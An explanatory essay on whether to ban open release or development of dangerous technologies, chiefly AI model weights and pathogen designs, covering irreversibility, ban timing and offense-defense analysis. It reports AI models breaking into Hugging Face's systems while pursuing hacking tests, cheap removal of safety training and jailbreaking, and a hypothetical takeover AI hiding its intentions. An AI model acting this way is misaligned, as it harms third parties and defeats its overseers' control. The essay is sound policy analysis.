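# Banning technologies that are unsafe to open-source, and why the ban may have to precede the invention

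## What open release is and why it cannot be reversed

Open release means publishing a technology, such as a program, a design or a set of instructions, in a form that anyone can copy. Scientists and programmers do it every day, and most of what they publish is harmless. But a few technologies may do more harm than good once anyone can copy them, and researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether the law should ban publishing them, or even making them. They argue most about the most capable AI models, but also about designs for biological weapons.

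When an AI developer finishes a model, it can keep the model for itself and a few partners, sell access to it, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Companies did all three in 2026. In April Anthropic, a US developer, decided that its Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June it began to sell a public version with guardrails against use in risky areas such as hacking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026).

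### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials. During training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After this has been repeated over a vast amount of text, the weights hold much of what the model has learned. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog.

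Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who obtains the weights gets the model without that expense and can also change it, for instance by fine-tuning, which is a further, shorter round of training on new material such as medical notes or text in a language the original model handled badly. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report, notes that customising a finished model typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch.

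Developers add safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests or let the developer detect and stop misuse. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Others, such as filters that check what users type and what the model answers, are outside the weights, and anyone running the model on their own computer can leave them out. People who have the weights can also remove the trained refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that a determined person can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, and that developers can at best hope to make the work onerous.

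### Open-weight and open-source

Most models like Kimi K3, which news reports often call "open source", are only open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, but the developer may keep back the training data and code used to produce them. A fully open-source model comes with the weights, data and code, under terms that let people use and change it freely. Several other arrangements fall between fully closed and fully open. For example, some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights.

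An organisation with only a model's weights can keep using the model and train it further. But it cannot easily rebuild the model with a different data mixture or training objective (*Project Greenhouse*, 2026), and it cannot check where the model came from. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that users of such a model "might not know what's in there".

The weights matter most for a ban on release because they are enough to run and alter the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore treat publishing the weights alone as an open release. A licence does little to limit how the weights are used. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence expressly prohibited it.

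### What the developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own or rented servers has several powers over the people who use it. Toh and Jain list these powers and conclude that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of them over that copy.

| Power | While the developer hosts the model | Once someone has downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and look for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what the copy does |
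| Limits on use | The developer can cap the number of requests and block whole subjects | The holder of the copy sets the limits |
| Banning users | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updating | A correction reaches every user at once | A correction reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The copy goes on working |

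Safeguards on hosted models also fail. Users find wordings that get around them, which is called jailbreaking, and developers do not expect to stop it completely. But a developer that notices a jailbreak on its own service can change the filter and close the user's account. After an open release, the developer will probably never learn of the misuse, and even if it did, it could do nothing about the user's copy.

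Some control remains after an open release. Moonshot still sells access to Kimi K3 through its own service, where it has every power listed in the table. Other companies can also host the model, and each can monitor and ban its own customers. But no single party can control every copy. A user banned by one host can switch to another, or run the model themselves if they have enough hardware.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it was able to restore the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, which has open weights and over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way.

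In the other, more drastic case, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It also disputed the reason for the order, as the company understood it, because the jailbreak in question had turned up only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Less than three weeks later the government relented, and Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, reported that access would return from 1 July. Whether or not the order was wise, it could be carried out and then undone. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped access only on Anthropic's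 own servers.

Anthropic's customers might draw the opposite lesson, since they lost a tool overnight through no fault of their own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. Because the developer can't rescind access, users can be sure that nobody will take the model away.

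### Why an open model cannot be closed

A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot undo the release of a model it has already published. It can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most open-weight models appear, to delete the files. Bengio and colleagues think that this significantly hinders casual misusers, but it does not stop a motivated person if anyone has saved the weights or posted them elsewhere. Some developers first release their models without using a site that could delete them. The French company Mistral, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another and no single party controls distribution.

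People also modify the models they download. They fine-tune them, merge them with other models, shrink them to run on cheaper machines and post the results, which others change again. Toh and Jain argue that the developer's pre-release tests of the original model provide little information about these modified versions.

Any precaution a developer wants to take therefore has to come before release. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot cut hacking data for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. It is uncertain how well this works. Casper and colleagues found good evidence that leaving out dangerous material can reduce what a model knows about biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss failed. They consider it an open question whether the method works for hacking, because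 the skills of attack and defence overlap so much.

This asymmetry can justify waiting even when a model is probably safe. Suppose a developer thinks its model would be dangerous in open form with probability *p*. Publishing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, and publishing a dangerous one brings a net harm *H*. A few more months of testing would settle which it is, but the delay would cause a loss *c*. On average, publishing at once is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*, since the developer then publishes only if the model is safe. So waiting is better whenever *pH* is larger than *c*. If the chance of danger is one in a hundred, the developer should wait whenever the harm would be more than a hundred times the loss from the delay.

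*H* is smaller for a hosted model, because the developer can stop the harm from growing by withdrawing the model. It may therefore be acceptable to sell access to a model whose weights should not be published. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, similarly recommend that the test result that counts as a warning be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

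Supporters of open release can accept the arithmetic but dispute the values used in it. Testing may never settle the question, in which case the wait has no natural end and *c* keeps rising. *H* is also only the marginal risk, meaning the harm this release adds beyond what people could already do. If an equally capable model is already public, *H* may be close to zero however dangerous the technology is. In 2024, NTIA acknowledged that developers cannot rescind access to published weights, but it still found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

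### Other things that copy, and things that do not

The same asymmetry holds for the blueprint of a weapon, the genetic sequence of a virus or the recipe for a poison, because all of these are information. Copying them takes almost no effort, the first owner still has them afterwards, and nobody can verify that the last copy is gone. If a journal retracts an article that contains a dangerous sequence, readers who saved the article still have the sequence.

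Technologies that depend on scarce materials are easier to control, even after their designs leak. Someone with a complete design for a nuclear weapon still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large industrial effort. Governments can count and guard such material, and sometimes take it back.

Many dangerous technologies require materials as well as information, and the danger of releasing the information depends largely on how much the material requirements hold people back. Making a virus from a published genetic sequence takes skill, equipment and often DNA from a commercial supplier. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, even after those sequences become public. Bengio and colleagues list DNA synthesis screening among the measures that build society's resilience to biological risks from AI.

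AI weights are also a mixture, because they are easy to store but need a lot of hardware to run. At one byte per number, Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about twenty of them just to hold the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors are the main concern for misuse of the largest open-weight models. NTIA adds that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands to take them down have more effect. Still, computing power is a weaker barrier than plutonium, because it has many lawful uses and anyone with the money can rent it from a cloud company.

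### Three moments and two kinds of ban

For anyone designing a ban, three moments in the life of a technology matter:

- **Invention** is when a laboratory first has a working version. For an AI capability, this is when training first produces weights that have it.
- **Release** is when someone first publishes the technology in a form that others can copy. Selling access to a hosted model comes before this point.
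- **Wide use** is when so many people hold copies, or depend on them, that a government would have to act against a great many of them to remove the technology.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and sold access to it on 17 July 2026, then published the weights on 27 July. During those ten days, it could still have decided against publishing them. Nobody can say as exactly when the model came into wide use, because copies of an open-weight model are hard to track.

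A release ban forbids publishing a technology but lets its maker keep it. An AI company under such a ban could go on using its model and selling access, with all the powers in the table above. A development ban forbids making the technology at all. Toh and Jain propose both for AI. They would stop the public from downloading the weights of frontier systems but let vetted organisations use them. Above a further limit, they propose that nobody should build or deploy a system. The US order of June 2026 suspended access to hosted models and left the weights where they were, so it was neither kind of ban.

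A release ban is less restrictive than a development ban, because people can still use the technology through its maker. But it leaves model weights that can be stolen, which a development ban would prevent if everyone obeyed it, and a thief has no reason to obey a release ban. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

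The two bans also have different deadlines. A release ban has to be in force before the technology is released. If it comes a week late, it can stop the next version but does nothing about the copies people already have. A development ban has to be in force before the technology is invented, because after that at least one laboratory already has it.

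## Why a ban may have to come before the invention

The argument for banning a technology before anyone has made it runs as follows:

1. A release ban works only while the maker keeps the technology secret.
2. Secrets escape, because someone steals them, leaks them or discovers the same thing independently.
3. Once a technology exists, its owners and users resist a ban.
4. Making a law takes years, while a release takes a moment and nobody can reverse it.
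5. So, for the most dangerous technologies, the ban must cover making the thing, and it must already be in force when someone becomes able to make it.

There is evidence for each of the four premises, but each also needs qualifying, and some of the evidence counts against the conclusion.

### Whether secrets hold

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a release ban restrains only the maker. But a leak often reaches fewer people than a public release. A spy agency that steals a model's weights has good reason to keep them to itself, which is still much better than letting anyone download them. So a release ban can do some good even after one or two others have obtained the secret.

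The early history of nuclear weapons supports the second premise. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. It had spies in the American bomb programme, but Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that without any espionage it would have succeeded within another year or two. Similarly, in the early 1970s British government cryptographers secretly worked out public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange private messages without first agreeing on a key. American academics reinvented and published it within a few years. Encryption protects people more than it helps attackers, so the world was better off for its publication.

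The conclusion is also weaker if foreign laboratories will make the same discovery anyway, because a country that bans the research at home then gains only the time until a foreign laboratory succeeds. A development ban still has an advantage over a release ban, because rivals have no finished invention to steal or to take as proof that it can be made. Bostrom thinks even a short delay can help if protective technology arrives in the meantime.

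In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for secrecy rather than a ban, in an email that Willison (2024) reproduces. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves very quickly to far beyond human ability. In that case, he argued, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", although for the time being sharing helped with recruitment. He wanted to stop publishing before the dangerous system existed but still expected OpenAI to build it, so his plan depended on the laboratory keeping its secret.

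Someone who expects secrecy to fail can also favour openness. On this view, governments should halt research on biological weapons worldwide before small groups can make them. They should also halt work on superintelligence, because an organisation that kept its work closed would probably stay ahead for less than five years, which may be too short to make such a system safe. But if the halt fails, it would be slightly better for everyone to have the technology and know who is building what than for a few secretive organisations to control it. The public could then see a dangerous group at work and shut it down. This assumes that people would notice every such group in time, which is hard to believe of a weapon that a few people could make in a rented laboratory.

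### Owners, users and legislators

Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work on the grounds that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war, many of them came to favour international control of atomic energy. By then, Bostrom writes, they had no control over nuclear policy.

Users can find it as hard as owners to give up a technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recalls that another House committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Drones from another Chinese company, DJI, were already common among American farmers, police forces and power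 companies when the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025. The two committees expect the same to happen with Chinese open-weight AI models, which American companies already use widely. They add that an AI model is harder to remove than a cell-tower radio, because people adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

Some of these users have begun to organise. Dille reported in December that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress to preserve access to open-weight AI models, citing lower AI costs across many industries (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

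Legislators can also learn from this resistance what benefits a ban would take away, because people defend a technology when they have found a use for it. Before the invention, there are no users to describe the benefits that a ban would prevent. If governments had forbidden academic work on encryption in 1970, hardly anyone would have objected, because nobody knew that online banking would depend on it.

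The fourth premise is truer of legislatures than of governments as a whole. The US order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models took effect immediately, but only because Anthropic hosted them. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order that gives the federal government early access to new AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he had declined to sign a nearly identical order less than two weeks earlier, and the only substantive change was that the access period before release fell from 90 days to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* cites the delay and the softer wording as further signs of how much influence technology executives had over the White House.

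Congress is slower. At a hearing on 2 December 2026, Republican congressman Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology looked entirely different by the time it took effect (quoted in Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). He meant this as a reason for caution. It is equally a reason to start early, though a legislature that does so knows less about what it is regulating.

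### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far by luck.

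Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Instead of needing plutonium or enriched uranium, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but among billions that is still a large number, and he expects that hundreds of cities would be lost.

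Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade, or something equally bad happens. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

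He doubts that governments could wait until a particular danger came into view. Countries need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate and set up institutions, and a few holdouts can delay the result for decades. Once a danger becomes obvious, protection could be needed much sooner than that. It could even be needed before the danger is obvious, if some people deny it or if nobody can explain it widely without spreading the dangerous knowledge. In his worst case, a laboratory publishes a result, a blogger works out how anyone could use it for mass destruction, and governments have hours or days to respond.

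This is the strongest form of the timing argument, but Bostrom does not use it to support a general ban on making dangerous things. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour narrower restraint, such as not working on biological weapons or on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. For dangers that nobody can foresee, he looks to intensive surveillance and strong global governance, and he says the surveillance might have to be in place before the invention. He does not decide whether this protection would be worth the risk of oppression.

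The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced, writing in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that reasoning about policy from very unlikely, extreme outcomes may produce bad policies. The objection about missing data is weaker against a technology that does not exist yet, since past data cannot show its effects. His worry about extreme cases applies to any ban that precedes the invention, because its supporters can argue only from imagined cases.

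### Banning something nobody understands yet

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and industries depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of an early ban stress how hard the technology will be to change later, while opponents stress how little is known about its effects early on.

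Even experts may not foresee what their field will make possible. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". After reading about this in a newspaper, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A government that had consulted Rutherford at the time would have seen no reason for a ban. If it had banned nuclear physics as a precaution, it would also have prevented nuclear power and much of modern medical imaging.

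AI has already surprised the people who worried about it early. The blogger Scott Alexander recalls, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could match a leading laboratory. They did not foresee how much computing power the best models would need. A ban written on that assumption would probably have focused on scientific papers and code, and might have barely covered weights or chips.

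Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This advice supports early release bans more clearly than early development bans, at least where the technology is safe in its maker's hands. Either ban is easier to correct than a release, because a legislature can repeal a law but nobody can withdraw a published model. But a development ban also cuts off the research that might show the ban to be a mistake. Under a release ban, the maker can go on testing the technology, so governments can find out whether they were right to worry.

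A legislature can reduce the problem by passing a law that takes effect only once a measurable condition is met, such as a particular test result. It then has to define what counts as dangerous, but doesn't have to predict which invention will meet that definition. Bostrom considers a similar approach to surveillance, in which governments build the system early and leave most of it unused. He admits that a system on standby would still make oppression easier.

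### How an early ban can backfire

A ban can draw attention to the thing it forbids. In Bostrom's story in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, Szilard has to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the idea. A government that bans nuclear physics has the same problem on a larger scale, because the dismissed physicists will wonder what the secret is. Some will work it out, and a few will tell their friends or publish it in protest.

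This objection is strong for biology, where a detailed list of forbidden experiments would also serve as a list of ideas. It is much weaker for AI, because it is well known that the leading companies are trying to build more capable models, and a hacker or terrorist would learn nothing useful from a limit on the computing power used in training.

An expected ban may also speed up what it is meant to prevent. Americans bought guns in record numbers after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, when many expected new restrictions. An AI developer that expects a release ban in January has a similar reason to publish in December, perhaps with less testing than it had planned, and the ban will then have no effect on copies people have already downloaded. Enforcing a ban soon after announcing it would reduce this incentive, but legislatures usually debate in public for months. A development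 ban can at least cover models that companies finished during the debate but have not released.

Governments can react in the same way. Szilard and Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons eventually led to the Manhattan Project. The United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and once officials took the danger seriously, they built it as fast as they could. Someone who tells a government today that a technology could be decisive in war may persuade it either to ban the technology or to race to build it.

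### Alexander's case for waiting

Alexander expects that open-weight models will eventually prove unsustainable, but he opposes putting political effort into banning them now. He thinks the public hates making even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, once the first small version of it happens. His examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. If he is right, campaigning for early action is thankless and takes a lot of political effort, and people should do it only where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

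He thinks a world takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this test. Such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, so there might be no small disaster first, and the research needed to make AI safe could take years. But he does not think this is mainly a problem of open weights. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would leave time to prepare if the closed models were safe. He therefore supports early action against takeover in general, but not an early ban on open release.

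Hacking does not meet the test. He predicts that criminals will use open-weight models to break into companies and do billions of dollars of damage, and that everyone will then panic and ban the models. He does not believe governments would stand by while the internet collapsed. If defenders turn out to be able to cope, no ban is needed.

Alexander thinks bioterrorism probably fails the test too. Most bioterrorists have been bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes such people a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so that an anthrax campaign kills two people instead of one. He expects those two deaths would be enough for the government to "ban everything".

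He raises the strongest counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. To estimate this risk roughly, suppose that each doubling takes three months and that serious attempts happen at random at an average rate of *r* per year. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings, or 27 months. The chance of no attempt in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With an average of one attempt every five years, the chance that the whole interval passes without a warning is about 64%. With one a year, it is about 11%.

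Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the result of this calculation from the first figure towards the second. He also thinks hacking alone will get people's attention. But even 11% is a lot if the next attack could kill millions, and an attack is a warning about AI only if investigators can tell that the attacker used it.

The gradual picture also fits some weapons better than others. Alexander points out that anthrax, ricin and botulinum do not scale. An attacker who becomes twice as capable with poisons like these may kill twice as many people, whereas a contagious disease can spread on its own. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make an agent that kills billions in a single release. Such an attack may have no small version, so if AI could help people make such an agent, bioterrorism would,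 like takeover, call for early action.

Alexander has other reasons for waiting. Open weights have many supporters who are sure of their cause, so he thinks a campaign for a ban would probably fail and use up goodwill that safety advocates need elsewhere. He also thinks these supporters are partly right, because only open weights let users truly own an AI, free of a company's rules.

### The warnings of 2026

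The Hugging Face incident helps show how people respond to a warning, but it cannot count as a successful prediction because it came before Alexander's essay and is part of his evidence. In July an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the company's investigators were blocked when they tried to analyse the attack with other models, so they used an open-weight model on their own machines. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had been responsible for the break-in.

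OpenAI's later investigation found that the models had been trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the attack was driven mainly by a research model that OpenAI had never released. Only a ban on development, not one on release, might have prevented the attack, which supports the argument for banning the making of a technology as well as its publication.

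People drew different lessons from the breach. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "will be solved in the open" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill is the quick reaction that Alexander describes, but it responded to a closed model, and a kill switch would do little about copies of an open one.

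The autumn's attacks are a better test, because they came after he wrote. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that a rise had begun in September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. In South Korea, several of the largest banks were breached within days of each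 other in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

So far the damage looks like what Alexander expected. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A ban on open-weight models would also have left the illegal resellers in business.

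His forecast of a panic and a ban had not come true by early December. On 22 September, after the summer's hacks, Trump defended his hands-off policy and cited competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). But his administration's approach was not consistently hands-off. CyberScoop had described a sharp turn towards government scrutiny of models before release, and by October the administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, regarded as a licensing system in effect. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

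Congress was still holding hearings. At the 2 December hearing, Democrats promised investigations and new rules. In November, members of both parties had outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks and would fine those that broke the rules. Burlison and others wanted to use existing laws first. But the main US hacking law requires intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the summer's incidents no human had asked the AI to break in. Witnesses disagreed about what the incidents meant. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said the incidents traced back to human decisions, since people had designed the test environments and set the models' objectives.

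About three months of attacks is a short test, and a more damaging attack could still bring the reaction Alexander predicts. But the rise in attacks began about three months after the Five Eyes warning, and three months later Congress was still discussing what to do. A response this slow may be tolerable for hacking, since most victims recover, but it would be far too slow for a contagious weapon.

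## How to judge whether a technology is unsafe to release

To decide which technologies a ban should cover, its designer can ask five questions, in this order:

1. What does the technology let an attacker do?
2. Who could do it already?
3. What else does the attacker need?
4. Can defenders use the same knowledge?
5. How fast can they put a defence in place?

Most of these questions come from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it. The paper considers only security, and a technology that fails its test can still be worth releasing for other benefits, so the answers alone are not enough to decide whether to ban it.

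### What a release adds for attackers

The answer to the first question should name one kind of misuse and one kind of attacker. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complain that researchers often lump threats together as "cybersecurity", although finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analysis. The attacker matters just as much, because a model that is little help to an amateur over a weekend may be a great help to a funded team over a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

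Publication makes a difference only to people who could use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is much wider for a model's weights than for a paper about the model, because many people can run a model they could not afford to train.

Kapoor and colleagues build their method around this comparison, which gives the marginal risk. They first describe the risk and the defences that exist without the open model. Then they ask what the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and what the analyst has assumed. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left the analysis incomplete. In one of their own two examples, open models added little to the risk of hacking, because hackers had long had automated tools for finding software flaws. In the other, open image models added a lot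 to the risk of fake sexual images, because people could now make them of a specific person without any skill in Photoshop.

People disagree about what to compare a release with. A developer may argue that its model adds nothing because a rival will soon publish one just as good. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others. If each of ten releases is 5% better than the last at some dangerous task, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but the total improvement is 63%. Shevlane and Dafoe's question is the better one for a legislature, because its rule binds the whole field. The developer's argument is stronger when the rival is in a country that the law cannot reach.

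Publication also creates few new attackers if hardly anyone can get the materials, equipment or skill that the instructions call for.

### What a release adds for defenders

Some knowledge is useful to attackers but nearly useless to defenders. The blueprint of a centrifuge can help someone enrich uranium for a bomb, but it does not help anyone build a better bunker. By contrast, a programmer who learns of a software flaw can fix it.

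Even a good defence may be slow to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often more like this case than like a software flaw, because it exploits people's habits. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

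Whether attackers or defenders gain can also depend on how much effort both sides put in. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a simple model of software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find *x* of them at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. On average, this leaves the attacker with *x*(*N* − *x*)/*N* usable flaws. If the program has ten flaws, the attacker has an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten.

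Better tools for finding flaws may help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so attackers can exploit the ones the defender missed. As both search more, the defender eventually finds them all. The defender also benefits if both sides use the same AI model, because they then tend to find the same flaws.

The result assumes that programmers add no new flaws, so the defender can eventually find them all, and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. Both assumptions often fail in practice. If both sides find all ten flaws but a quarter of users have not installed the fixes, the attacker can use all ten against those users. Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a case in which defenders may never catch up. A ship under missile attack probably cannot fire enough missiles to block every path to it. They left attacks with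 pathogens to future work.

### Three technologies compared

| | AI that finds software flaws | AI that assists in making pathogens | Nuclear weapon designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could do | Break into computer systems | Start an epidemic that spreads by itself | Destroy a city |
| Who could do it already | Skilled hackers | Some states and specialists | Nuclear-armed states |
| What else the attacker needs | Computing power | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium |
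| Whether defenders can use the knowledge | Yes, to fix the same flaws | Partly, to develop tests and vaccines | Hardly at all |
| How fast a defence can arrive | Often weeks, plus the time users take to install it | Often years, and for some viruses not yet | No adequate defence exists |

Nuclear weapon designs do worst on the last two questions, but publishing one would arm few people because fissile material is so hard to make. Publishing how to make the material is therefore more dangerous than publishing the design. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made countries such as India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping them protect their own.

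Pathogens are a harder case because the difficulty of laboratory work has kept people safe, and AI may reduce it. In 2024, *Public Safety*, a chapter of NTIA's report on open weights, pointed out that information may not be the main obstacle to making biological weapons, since someone still has to produce the agent in a laboratory. It judged that no model then offered more help than the internet. That is no longer safe to assume, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment failed. A novice with such a model still needs materials and equipment, but can get expert-level advice. Defending against a pathogen can also be difficult, and scientists still have no vaccine against HIV.

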